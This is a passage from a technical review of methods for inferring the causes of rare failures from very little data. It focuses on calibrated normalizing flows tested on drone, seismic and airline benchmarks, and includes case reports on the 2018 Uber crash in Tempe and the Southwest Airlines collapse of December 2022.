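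The explanation there is that learning how much datasets vary requires many datasets, and the analyst has only two. The same probably applies to β. More hours of normal flight data improve the model of normal flight, but they provide little information about how far a failure should depart from it. Dawson and colleagues add that if failures lie very far from normal operation, pulling the model towards normal operation may be wrong at any β.

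### What other remedies assume

Researchers who train generative models on a few examples, mostly images, have tried many ways to add information. One is transfer, which means training a model on a large related dataset and then adjusting it to the small one. Dawson and colleagues describe a version that preserves how similar the generated examples are to one another. Applied to drones, this method would assume that damaged flights differ from each other in the same ways as healthy flights, such as wind and speed. It could not learn how flights vary with the severity of the damage.

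Data augmentation creates extra examples by altering real ones. An engineer could mirror a flight with a jammed left aileron to produce one with a jammed right aileron. This is reasonable if the aircraft is symmetrical, but less so if a single propeller twists it to one side. Engineers have to work out such rules again for each machine. A pretrained generator can replace hand-written rules, but Dawson and colleagues note that it needs a minimum amount of data from similar cases.

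*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) cites several methods that learn from a single image. One photograph contains thousands of small patches, so a model can learn how texture varies within it. A flight log likewise contains many moments. But a model trained on one photograph or one log does not learn how photographs or logs differ from each other.

Another approach restricts the shape of the distribution. A log-concave density has a single peak and no gaps, and its logarithm never curves upwards. For the four braking delays, the best log-concave fit would cover everything from 2 to 14, including 7, but would still exclude a delay of 15. It also can't represent two separate causes with a gap between them or an arc like the one in the toy problem. *The modal age of Statistics* (2018) notes that such a fit has no setting to tune, unlike a penalised fit, which has a penalty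 strength. According to *Theoretical properties of the log-concave maximum likelihood estimator of a multidimensional density* (2009), a sample can't show whether the true distribution is log-concave.

Ruthotto and Treister study flow matching, which trains a model to move random noise gradually towards the data. If they penalise the speed of this movement, the model can still come close to copying the training data, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that can leave the output close to the original noise. Penalising roughness, meaning how sharply the speed changes from place to place, worked much better. On six test distributions in one and two dimensions, with 100 to 3,000 points, models trained this way had errors similar to or lower than those of a well-tuned standard method.

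The guarantee becomes impractical in higher dimensions. With *D* dimensions, the method must penalise derivatives of an order above *D*/2, and the data points must be numerous and varied enough to determine any polynomial of degree below that order. With 21 dimensions, that means eleventh derivatives and at least 44 million points. The method might work with fewer points, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

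Physical structure reduces the number of things to learn. Dawson and colleagues don't ask the flow to discover how a drone flies. They assume that its rotation rates follow a linear rule:

rotation rates = A × orientation + K × (commanded − actual orientation) + d + noise

*A* and *K* are three-by-three tables of numbers and *d* is a set of three constants, so there are 21 unknowns. Known geometry then converts the rotation rates into the next orientation. The rule makes 58 data points far more informative if it still holds during the failure. An aileron that sticks, breaks free and sticks again would violate it, because the 21 numbers would change partway through.

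### What a single failure can identify

The failure flight has 58 points with three angles each, or 174 measurements for 21 unknowns. Whether that is enough depends on what the drone was doing. If the autopilot commanded the same orientation throughout, the effect of *K* on the commanded orientation would be constant and impossible to distinguish from *d*. The data could then determine at most 12 combinations of the 21 unknowns, and the rest would depend on the prior.

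The simpler aileron example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the autopilot commands a roll of 10 degrees a second and the drone steadily rolls at 4. The aileron might be working at 40 percent strength, or it might be healthy while a steady wind subtracts 6. More readings under the same command would not separate these explanations, but changing the command could. At −10, the weak aileron would produce a roll of −4, while the healthy one in the same wind would produce −16. A short log with varied commands can therefore be more informative than a long one with a single command.

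A log with enough variation may identify the damage in one flight fairly well. The posterior then describes the analyst's remaining uncertainty about that damage, not the range of damage across a fleet, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, if the flight had a jammed aileron, new examples drawn from the posterior will be variations on that jam and will never include a broken rudder. Dawson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't estimate the risk of failure.

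One failure can't show the range across a fleet, which has to come from other failures or from assumptions. Even for a single number, such as the angle at which ailerons jam, the usual estimate of variance from *N* failures divides by *N* − 1, which is zero when *N* is 1.

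## Experiments fitting generative models to one or a few failures

Dawson and colleagues designed calibrated normalizing flows, or CalNF, to avoid choosing between a model that copies a few failures and one that stays too close to normal operation. CalNF still resamples the failures and uses nominal data, but it does both inside a single flow. MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025), a news article about the work, compares the method to running a model of the system backwards, from the outcome to the conditions that could have produced it. The flow learns what is physically possible from the nominal data, and the failure data then narrow down the most likely explanation.

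### How CalNF learns from a failure

The method has four steps:

1. Draw *K* resamples of the failure data, as in bootstrapping. The main experiments use five.
2. Train one conditional flow, meaning a flow that takes a label as well as random noise. The label is a list of *K* numbers. The first resample has the label [1, 0, 0, 0, 0], the second has [0, 1, 0, 0, 0], and so on. These are called one-hot labels. The nominal data have the zero label, [0, 0, 0, 0, 0].
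3. Penalise the flow when its posteriors for different resamples disagree.
4. Freeze the flow and search for the label, c*, whose posterior best fits all the failure data. The search starts from the average of the one-hot labels, [0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2].

The resamples differ a lot. A resample of 58 points contains about 37 distinct ones on average, and a resample of four failures has a 32 percent chance of missing any particular one. If the flow had fitted a chance feature of one resample, the penalty in step 3 would push it towards something the other resamples support.

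Averaging labels is different from averaging models in an ensemble. Suppose two resamples of late-braking crashes give posteriors centred on delays of 500 ms and 900 ms, while normal operation is centred on 0. An ensemble averages the two densities, so it has one peak at 500 ms and another at 900 ms. Now suppose the flow shifts its noise by 500 ms times the first number in the label plus 900 ms times the second. The label [0.5, 0.5] then produces a single peak at 700 ms, in the gap that the ensemble may leave nearly empty. A real flow can also bend and stretch the distribution, and nothing guarantees that a label between two others gives a sensible one. The search checks only that the result fits the recorded failures.

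Training minimises this loss:

loss = − (average ELBO of the *K* resamples, each with its own label)
− (ELBO of the nominal data, with the zero label)
− (ELBO of all the failure data, with label c)
+ β × (sum of KL(qᵢ, qⱼ) over all pairs of resamples)

This β controls how closely the resample posteriors must resemble each other, unlike the β in prior regularization. Its effect depends on *K*, because the formula averages the resamples' ELBOs but sums the disagreements over ordered pairs of resamples. Five resamples give 20 ordered pairs and ten give 90, so doubling *K* at the same β makes the penalty several times stronger.

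Each ELBO is an average over its dataset, so the nominal data don't outweigh the failures. In the drone problem, each failure record has about 77 times the weight of a nominal one.

The third line of the loss means that the flow is not strictly frozen. In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the network and updating the label, which Dawson and colleagues describe as equivalent to optimising both together. The network therefore trains directly on the full failure dataset through the label c. If it had trained only on the resamples and then been frozen, the last step could have adjusted just five numbers, leaving little room for overfitting. With alternating updates, the whole network can adapt to the failures, so most of the protection against overfitting has to come from the nominal data and the resamples, which train the same network.

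### What the theorem guarantees

Dawson and colleagues prove that the failure posterior can't be arbitrarily far from the nominal one. Let *L* be the flow's sensitivity to its label, so that changing the label by a distance *d* moves any output by at most L × d. Then

W₂(nominal posterior, failure posterior) ≤ L × ‖c*‖

where W₂ is the second-order Wasserstein distance and ‖c*‖ is the length of the label, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The proof takes one draw of noise and passes it through the flow twice, once with the zero label and once with c*. The two outputs differ by at most L‖c*‖. Since this holds for every draw, it gives a way of moving one distribution onto the other in which nothing travels further than that.

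For the braking example, *L* is √(5² + 9²), or 10.3, and the label [0.5, 0.5] has length 0.71. The bound is 7.3, slightly more than the true distance of 7.

Dawson and colleagues call this implicit regularization, but the loss penalises neither *L* nor the length of the label, so training can increase both. *L* also has to be large if the failures are far from normal operation, because every one-hot label has length 1. In the braking example, the flow must move its output by 9 between the zero label and the second resample's label, so *L* can't be less than 9. The bound therefore loosens as the failures become more unusual. An analyst would have to calculate *L* and ‖c*‖ after training to find out how much the bound restricts a particular model.

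*L* is hard to determine for the flows in the experiments, which build their invertible functions from short curve segments called splines. Dawson and colleagues give a limit based on the steepness of the splines. But that steepness describes how quickly the output changes with the noise, whereas the theorem concerns how quickly it changes with the label, and that rate also depends on the network that positions the splines.

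### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Unknowns | Nominal records | Failure records | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 2 | 1,000 | 20 | New artificial points |
| Seismic imaging | 100 | 100 | 4 | 500 simulated |
| Drone | 21 | 2,235 from ten flights | 58 from one flight | 69 from another flight |
| Airline network | 24 | 9 days | 4 days | 4 other days |

The toy problem is the pair of interlocking arcs from the discussion of prior regularization. In the seismic imaging problem, the unknowns are the ground densities in a ten-by-ten grid, and each record holds 900 measurements of a simulated wave from nine receivers. The "failure" records come from a different pattern of densities and involve no actual failure, so this problem tests inference from scarce data but nothing about safety. The airline problem uses days from Southwest Airlines' scheduling crisis of December 2022,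 with roughly 90 to 100 flights a day among the airline's four busiest airports.

Only the drone benchmark involves an autonomous machine that lost some of its controls. Its data come from ALFA. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a newer collection of drone anomalies, describes ALFA as the most widely used dataset of its type.

### Failures at the flick of a switch

Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) made the recordings in *ALFA* at an airport near Pittsburgh. They flew a model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan and a single electric engine, and changed its autopilot software so that someone on the ground could switch off the engine or lock a control surface in flight. A safety pilot stood by, and the engine and all the control surfaces worked normally again as soon as the pilot took over.

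| Fault | Flights | Seconds with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Engine off | 23 | 362 |
| One or both ailerons stuck level | 8 | 450 |
| Rudder stuck fully left or right | 3 | 41 |
| Elevator stuck level | 2 | 23 |
| Rudder and aileron stuck at zero | 1 | 27 |
| None | 10 | – |

Keipour and colleagues report a total of 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes with a fault, but the rows of their table add up to 67 and 15. They also count 24 flights with control-surface faults, a figure that *UAV-SEAD* repeats, but the table lists only 14, plus the ten flights with no fault. *TGTV* (2026), a fault-detection paper, counts 36 faulty flights, ten fault-free flights and one unlabelled flight in the files, which fits the lower count.

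Because the faults were switched on deliberately, the log records what went wrong and when, to within about a fifth of a second, so it is clear where the nominal part ends. But the faults are cleaner than real ones because they begin suddenly, stay constant and leave the rest of the aircraft undamaged. Keipour and colleagues left out faults that the safety pilot might not have recovered from, such as an elevator stuck fully down. The collection also has no sensor faults or gradual wear.

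The ten fault-free flights last 558 seconds, so Dawson and colleagues' 2,235 nominal points amount to about four per second. At that rate, the 58 failure points cover about 15 seconds and the 69 test points about 17. The total of 32 seconds matches ALFA's two flights with the rudder stuck to the right, so the points may come from those flights, though this is only a guess from the durations. If both sets of points come from flights with the same fault, the test shows that a model of one stuck rudder can predict another. Predicting a stuck elevator from a stuck rudder would be much harder, and probably impossible.

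### Scores on unseen failures

Dawson and colleagues compare the methods by their ELBO on failure records left out of training. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over four training runs with different random seeds. For the two methods that penalise distance from the nominal model, the table shows the best result from three penalty strengths.

| Benchmark | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty | Ensemble of five flows | CalNF |
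|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | −1.04 ± 0.06 | −1.67 ± 0.05 | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Seismic | 44.7 ± 0.39 | 36.7 ± 2.94 | 46.1 ± 0.42 | 46.4 ± 0.26 |
| Drone | 3.26 ± 1.54 | −1.54 ± 4.31 | 6.65 ± 0.98 | 7.55 ± 0.60 |
| Airline | −2.23 ± 0.09 | −5.80 ± 2.45 | −2.23 ± 0.06 | −2.11 ± 0.13 |

Higher scores are better. They are in nats (natural logarithm units) per dimension, so an advantage of 1 means the probability density is 2.7 times as high for each dimension. Scores can be positive because densities can exceed 1. The seismic and airline rows use rescaled units, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

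CalNF clearly beats the KL penalty on the drone, where its lead of 4.29 is about five times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over the ensemble is much less certain. That lead is about 1.6 standard errors on the drone (0.90), 1.2 for seismic imaging and 1.7 for the airline, all below the usual threshold of about 2. On the toy problem, the ensemble is slightly ahead, although the paper's text says that CalNF does better than the baselines on all problems.

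These standard errors cover only the randomness of training, because every drone run used the same failed flight for training and the same second failed flight for testing. ALFA has 14 flights with control-surface faults, so there are 182 ways to train on one and test on another. Dawson and colleagues report one of them. Running the rest would show how often training on a single failure is enough and how much that depends on the two faults being alike. At 78 minutes of training per run, all 182 would take about ten days on one graphics processor.

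The scores also cast doubt on one part of the argument for CalNF. Dawson and colleagues motivate it partly by arguing that the strength of the KL penalty is hard to choose. That choice matters a great deal on the toy problem, where scores range from −3.22 to −1.04. On the drone, changing the strength by a factor of a hundred only moves the score between 2.87 and 3.26, well within the variation between runs. The seismic and airline scores hardly change either. On these three problems, a better-chosen penalty within that range would not have made the KL method match CalNF, so CalNF's advantage must come from something else.

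The Wasserstein penalty's poor results are harder to interpret because that method uses a different type of flow, which transforms the noise continuously over time. Dawson and colleagues also tried CalNF with other flows. One trained faster but scored slightly worse, and a continuous flow was much slower.

A method can achieve a good ELBO without finding the right cause. In the seismic problem, CalNF scores 46.4 and the ensemble 46.1, but Dawson and colleagues' pictures show that only CalNF recovered the correct shape of the underground densities. Different density patterns can produce similar waves, and the ELBO mostly measures how well the waves match. The true densities are known in this problem, so readers can check the pictures against them.

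The drone test has no such comparison. Dawson and colleagues plot predicted motion against the unseen flight, but they score predictions only a quarter of a second ahead, and an aircraft doesn't turn far in that time. ALFA's labels would allow a more direct check of the cause. A rudder stuck hard to the right should appear in the 21 unknowns as a weak response to yaw commands and a constant turn to one side. If the posterior showed a weak roll response instead, the diagnosis would be wrong even if the short-range predictions were good.

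### Which parts of CalNF matter

Dawson and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing three parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributes: the search for the best label (using a constant label instead), the nominal data, and the resampling.

| Benchmark | Full CalNF | No label search | No nominal data | No resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | −0.90 ± 0.1 | −0.96 ± 0.2 | −1.12 ± 0.2 | −1.03 ± 0.2 |
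| Seismic | 46.3 ± 0.2 | 46.2 ± 0.4 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 43.9 ± 2.8 |
| Drone | 6.95 ± 1.2 | 7.86 ± 1.0 | −9.22 ± 10 | −3.65 ± 11 |
| Airline | −2.01 ± 0.1 | −2.02 ± 0.1 | −2.03 ± 0.2 | −2.05 ± 0.1 |

Full CalNF scores 6.95 on the drone here, against 7.55 in the main comparison. The method's description is the same in both, so the 0.6 difference gives a rough idea of how much an average of four runs can vary. That difference is two thirds of CalNF's lead over the ensemble.

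The label search, which is the "calibration" in the method's name, makes no measurable difference. On the drone, the version without it scores higher, 7.86 against 6.95, though that difference is also within the noise. On the other three problems, the search helps by 0.1 or less in the table's units. Dawson and colleagues report that it improved the seismic score for every number of resamples they tried, but someone who wants a simpler method could still reasonably start with the constant label.

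The nominal data and the resampling matter far more, at least on the drone. The average falls to −9.22 without nominal data and to −3.65 without resampling. Standard deviations of 10 and 11 suggest that some runs did very badly while others did much better. Dawson and colleagues attribute most of CalNF's improvement to resampling, which fits the seismic results. On the drone and the toy problem, however, removing the nominal data hurt performance more than removing resampling did.

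That makes sense for the drone, because fifteen seconds of one flight may not contain enough varied commands to determine all 21 unknowns, and ten normal flights show how the aircraft responds when its controls work. A stuck rudder leaves the roll and pitch responses largely intact, so much of what the flow learns from normal flight still applies.

### Why the ensemble did better than expected

The ensemble's results seem to conflict with Lemma 2, according to which averaging models fitted to resampled data achieves nothing when data are sparse. This is partly because the ensemble in the main comparison also trained on nominal data, which the lemma doesn't consider. When Dawson and colleagues tested resampling alone, without nominal data, it did very badly on the drone problem, scoring −5.81 compared with 6.65 for the version with nominal data.

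The toy problem is a better test of the lemma because its unknowns are observed almost directly, as the lemma requires. The ensemble without nominal data scored −1.33, while a single flow with the weakest KL penalty, which is close to no penalty, scored −3.22. Resampling and averaging therefore helped a lot where the lemma implies no benefit.

Early stopping probably accounts for some of the benefit, since these flows trained for only 200 passes through the data and may not have reached the best fit that the lemma assumes. The scoring rule also favours averages, because it heavily penalises a single flow that gives a test point almost no probability. An ensemble of five gives each point at least a fifth of the highest density that any member gives it, so its score there is never more than log 5, or 1.6 nats, below its best member's. On the toy problem, that is 0.8 nats per dimension.

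On the airline problem, the ensemble did slightly better without nominal data, scoring −2.07 rather than −2.23. The −2.07 is also higher than CalNF's −2.11 in the main comparison. With four days for training and four for testing, this benchmark can hardly distinguish any of the methods except the Wasserstein penalty.

### How few failures are too few

Dawson and colleagues varied the number of failures in the toy problem while keeping 1,000 nominal points. With 100 failures or more (10 percent of the nominal data), CalNF's score levelled off at a high value. It began to deteriorate between 50 and 20 failures (5 to 2 percent) and dropped sharply below 20 (2 percent).

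The main toy experiment, with 20 failures, is at the edge of the sharp drop. The ratio of failures to nominal examples is 2.6 percent in the drone problem, 4 percent in seismic imaging and 44 percent in the airline problem. It would be far lower in a working fleet. If this ratio determined performance, an operator could improve the model by discarding normal flights. That seems unlikely, since the loss averages over the nominal data however much there is. The number and variety of failures probably matter more. The experiment kept the amount of nominal data fixed, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

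The best value of β also depended on the number of failures. A large β, which penalizes disagreement strongly, helped when failures were very scarce but hurt when they were plentiful. Dawson and colleagues used a β of 1 in all the main experiments, and it worked adequately on all four problems, but an analyst with five failures has no obvious way to tell whether a larger value would work better.

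### Using the failure model as a detector

A model of a past failure can also help recognise a new one. Dawson and colleagues scored each new record by its ELBO under the calibrated failure posterior and measured how well the score separated failures from normal records. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a random failure record as more suspicious than a random normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

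| Detector | Seismic | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Existing flow-based detector | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.17 |
| With a hand-tuned KL penalty | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.09 |
| With a hand-tuned Wasserstein penalty | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| CalNF | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |

CalNF is best on the seismic data and second on the drone, where it varies less between runs than the KL detector. A score of 0.70 is still modest, since it means that a normal record would look more suspicious than a failed one in three out of ten comparisons. Dawson and colleagues describe the failed elevator in their example flight as relatively easy to detect. They consider it harder to work out how the damage changed the aircraft's response, so that someone can design a controller to cope with it.

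On the drone, the ensemble had the second-best ELBO but detected failures no better than guessing, scoring exactly 0.50 in every run. A poor detector's results would vary a little between runs, so the ensemble may have given every record the same score. A high ELBO on failure records doesn't ensure that a model can distinguish them from normal ones, because the model may give high probability to both. A detector built on one known failure could also miss a different kind of damage, because the new records might not resemble the records it was trained on.

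Dawson and colleagues also tried CalNF on images, with one category as the nominal data and 64 examples of another as the failures. On small colour photographs, an ordinary flow scored 148.6 bits per dimension, an ensemble 85.9 and CalNF 23.3. The text describes these scores as negative log-likelihoods, for which lower is better, although the caption states that higher is better. CalNF therefore overfitted much less than the others. It was still a poor model of the photographs, since assigning equal probability to all 256 possible brightness values would score 8 bits per dimension.

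### Cost and limits

CalNF takes longer to train than a single penalised flow because each step evaluates the likelihood for every resample and once more for the label. On the drone, training took 78 minutes, compared with 76 for the ensemble and 31 for the KL penalty. The airline model took almost three hours, about twice as long as with the KL penalty. These are short times for an accident investigation, and Dawson and colleagues estimate that the whole project used less than $200 of cloud computing. Once trained, the model is as fast as any other flow of the same type.

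The CalNF paper acknowledges a serious limit, which is that the method doesn't estimate the probability of failure. That would require a measure of exposure as well as the failure records.

The method also assumes that failures share some structure with normal operation. A drone with a stuck rudder still obeys the same aerodynamics, and an airline in a snowstorm still moves aircraft between the same airports. But if a wing breaks off, the drone's normal flights may reveal very little about how it will move. Training one flow on both normal and failure data could then be useless or even harmful. None of the four benchmarks tests such a case, so there is no measurement of how much a failure can differ from normal operation before CalNF stops working.

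CalNF also requires a formula or simulator that predicts the data from the unknown conditions. One is usually available for robots. In the MIT article, Chuchu Fan, one of CalNF's developers, says that engineers understand the physics of robots well enough to model them, whereas the airline's scheduling system was proprietary and the team had to build its own approximation from public flight times. If the approximation is wrong, CalNF will still return a posterior and may attribute the approximation's errors to the failure.

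### Generating faults without explaining them

Later researchers have mostly changed the task or the data instead of repeating these experiments on more failures. In *FaultDiffusion*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) generate artificial fault recordings for industrial equipment but don't try to infer a hidden cause. They train a diffusion model on plentiful normal recordings, freeze it, and then train a small added module, called an adapter, on the few fault recordings. The adapter learns the difference between normal and faulty behaviour. Like CalNF, this method assumes that a fault is a modification of normal operation, but it doesn't need a formula for the physics.

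To discourage near-copies of the few examples, Xu and colleagues add a term meant to reward differences between generated recordings. The printed formula adds the squared difference to a loss that training minimises, which would make the recordings more alike, so the sign is presumably a misprint. Even with the sign corrected, the term would reward unrealistic variations, such as valve faults that no real valve would have, as well as realistic ones.

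Xu and colleagues tested the method on ten types of fault from two standard benchmarks, a simulated chemical plant and a set of industrial valves. It beat three earlier generators on nine of the ten by a measure of overall similarity to real faults, and on six in reproducing the correlations between sensors. They also trained a classifier to distinguish real recordings from generated ones, with a score of 0 for guessing and 0.5 for getting every case right. One fault type scored 0.075, so the classifier could barely tell the difference. The other nine scored between 0.38 and 0.50, which means it was right at least 88 percent of the time. The generated recordings are more realistic than those from earlier generators but usually still easy to recognise as artificial. A fault detector trained on them could learn to recognise the generator's mistakes.

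### Estimating the missing probability

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) cites CalNF among earlier uses of flows for rare events and introduces FAMIS, a method for estimating the probability of failure, which CalNF does not estimate. FAMIS learns where failures lie by querying a function that returns whether the system would fail under any chosen set of conditions, so it needs no recorded failures. This function is usually a simulator, so FAMIS suits someone who can test as many cases as their computing resources allow.

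FAMIS trains several distributions through one shared flow, much as CalNF does. CalNF adds a penalty that keeps its resample posteriors similar, because they all come from the same failures and any differences are probably noise. FAMIS instead penalizes similarity, so that its distributions explore different ways of failing. If two of them concentrated on failures caused by icy roads, the method might overlook failures caused by glare.

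The two methods could in principle work together, because Helal and Elvira allow the input conditions to follow a posterior learned from observed data. An analyst might use CalNF to infer the damage in a failed flight, then use FAMIS to calculate how often a drone with that damage would leave its safe flight path. This would give the risk given the damage, but the analyst would still need fleet records to determine how often the damage occurs.

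### Diagnosis from simulations and by AI agents

A simulator that can produce faults can replace real failure data altogether. *Fast Bayesian equipment condition monitoring via simulation based inference* (2026) does this for heat exchangers, which can clog, leak or do both. It trains a network on 50,000 simulated histories with known causes to infer the type of fault, when it began and how severe it is. The test cases were also synthetic. With that many examples, overfitting to a handful of failures is no longer the main worry, but the network can only infer faults that someone thought to simulate. For example, simulating a drone's rudder stuck at every angle would not provide any examples of a cracked hinge.

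*RoboDx* (2026) offers separate evidence for the value of a forward model, which predicts what each possible cause would produce. It tests AI agents that run checks on faulty robot software and then name the cause. In 46 of the 52 wrong answers by one model, Opus, the agent had collected enough information to identify the right cause but lacked the simulator's output for each hypothesis. In one case, a robot with a low heading gain, which makes it turn too weakly towards its target, would have finished its mission in 20 seconds. The actual robot took 22 seconds, so that fault alone couldn't be the cause. When the agents received the simulated outputs for every hypothesis, they named the right cause on almost every task, but their own predictions of those outputs didn't help. CalNF makes this comparison during fitting, since the likelihood term in its ELBO scores every candidate cause by how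 well it predicts the log.

A simulated replay isn't always possible. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that diagnose software failures in autonomous heavy vehicles from the incident recording alone. *RAPT* (2026) also works from recordings, but of humanoid robots. Its diagnostic system assigned 16 real failures to 21 predefined categories, such as an unexpected payload or contact with an obstacle. Adding a single camera image to the robot's internal sensor data improved the system's accuracy, mainly by helping it tell outside disturbances from faults in the robot. At least five categories had no example, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the system recognises those causes.

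## Case reports on individual failures

An investigator who studies one failure closely can use evidence that a benchmark leaves out, such as phone records, company documents and interviews with the people involved. A case report can show that a particular chain of causes is possible, but not how common it is.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its experimental driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main public account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators data from the whole 39-minute drive, but less than six seconds of it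 records the failure.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
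| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it generated a plan to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

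The system then held back from braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and started a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

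Based on a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the discarded tracking history probably mattered more than the one-second pause before braking. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared. Uber also limited the build-up of braking to 5 metres per second cubed, so the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that force. Under both limits, braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, however, the car had about 48 metres left and could have stopped in about 42 under the same limits.

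### What the Tempe log left out

Other parts of the explanation are not in the log of those seconds. Uber's software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. Since it never classified the woman as a pedestrian, the log contains no example of this gap, and the investigators had to learn about it from the system's design. Uber also had to supply the reason for action suppression, and said it was worried about violent braking in response to false alarms.

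The Volvo's own emergency braking system was off during the drive. Both companies told the investigators that the system's radar might interfere with Uber's and that the brakes had no rule for handling commands from two systems. The Volvo's factory modules recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the crash, but most of that duplicated Uber's data on the car's motion.

The evidence about what the operator was doing conflicted. She told the investigators that she had been using the tablet that displays the driving system's status, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's records showed no interaction at that time. A streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the drive, and video from inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds to one second before impact.

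The full recording shows that the operator's inattention was a habit rather than a momentary lapse, which six seconds of video could not establish. The operator was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road one lap earlier. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time.

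Investigators then learned from company records and interviews why nobody had corrected this. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The checks Uber did make caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan.

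The official probable cause is the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. An analyst with only the driving log could have found the software faults but almost none of these causes. Ranking the causes also depends on expert judgement, and another investigator could accept every fact in the report but rank the software first.

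Uber's earlier failures would have been little help in predicting this one. Its test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, the test car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in two, a passer-by vandalised it. A model fitted to these cases would have had many examples of rear-end collisions but none of a car hitting a pedestrian. Data from normal driving were probably more useful, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators said they had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

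### The Southwest Airlines collapse

Dawson and colleagues also used CalNF to study a much larger event, Southwest Airlines' cancellation of more than 16,000 flights in late December 2022, which disrupted the journeys of over two million passengers. People dispatched the aircraft, assigned the crews and decided what to cancel, so Southwest's network was not an autonomous system. But the statistical problem is similar to that of a failed drone, because there were only a few days of failure data and the public records omit an important variable, the locations of the aircraft each morning.

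The crisis had two phases. From December 21 to 24, bad weather and operational problems raised cancellations from under 5 percent of scheduled flights to over 50 percent. From December 25 to 29, dispatchers cancelled up to 77 percent of scheduled flights in advance to reset the network. Dawson and colleagues analysed only the first four days because the later data mostly reflect the airline's intervention.

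They built a queueing model, which simulates how aircraft wait for one another. It takes the published schedule and moves through each day in steps of 15 minutes:

1. Each flight due to leave has some chance of cancellation, which rises as the airport runs out of aircraft.
2. A flight that isn't cancelled joins the runway queue if an aircraft is available. Otherwise, it waits for the next step.
3. Each airport handles take-offs and landings one at a time. The average time each one takes, called the service time, covers taxiing, de-icing and air traffic control.
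4. The aircraft flies for a random time around the average for its route, then queues to land.
5. After landing, it needs a minimum turnaround time before it can fly again.

For ten airports, the model has 140 hidden quantities: 100 average travel times between airports, and four quantities for each airport (service time, turnaround time, starting number of aircraft and baseline cancellation rate). The observations are the actual departure and arrival times and the cancellations, for roughly 400 to 500 flights a day.

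The first finding is that ground service times rose at three of the four busiest airports, Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which all had severe cold. They did not rise significantly at the fourth, Las Vegas, which had no severe cold. This match with the weather is reassuring because the model had no weather data.

The second finding is that the inferred number of aircraft at each airport was close to normal on the first day, but a shortage developed and grew at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the next three days. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft bound for them passed through Denver or Chicago Midway on the way. Dawson and colleagues suggest that delays at the cold airports left the warm ones with too few aircraft for their own departures.

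### Why the aircraft shortage is not a proven cause

Dawson and colleagues write that all sides had already agreed that winter weather was a major factor. In its own report, Southwest also cited a lack of de-icing equipment at critical airports. The pilots' union emphasised poor crew management, and the press emphasised the network's structure, in which aircraft fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub. The longer service times are consistent with the airline's explanation, and the spread of the shortage is consistent with the press's. The model does not include crews, so neither finding tests the union's explanation.

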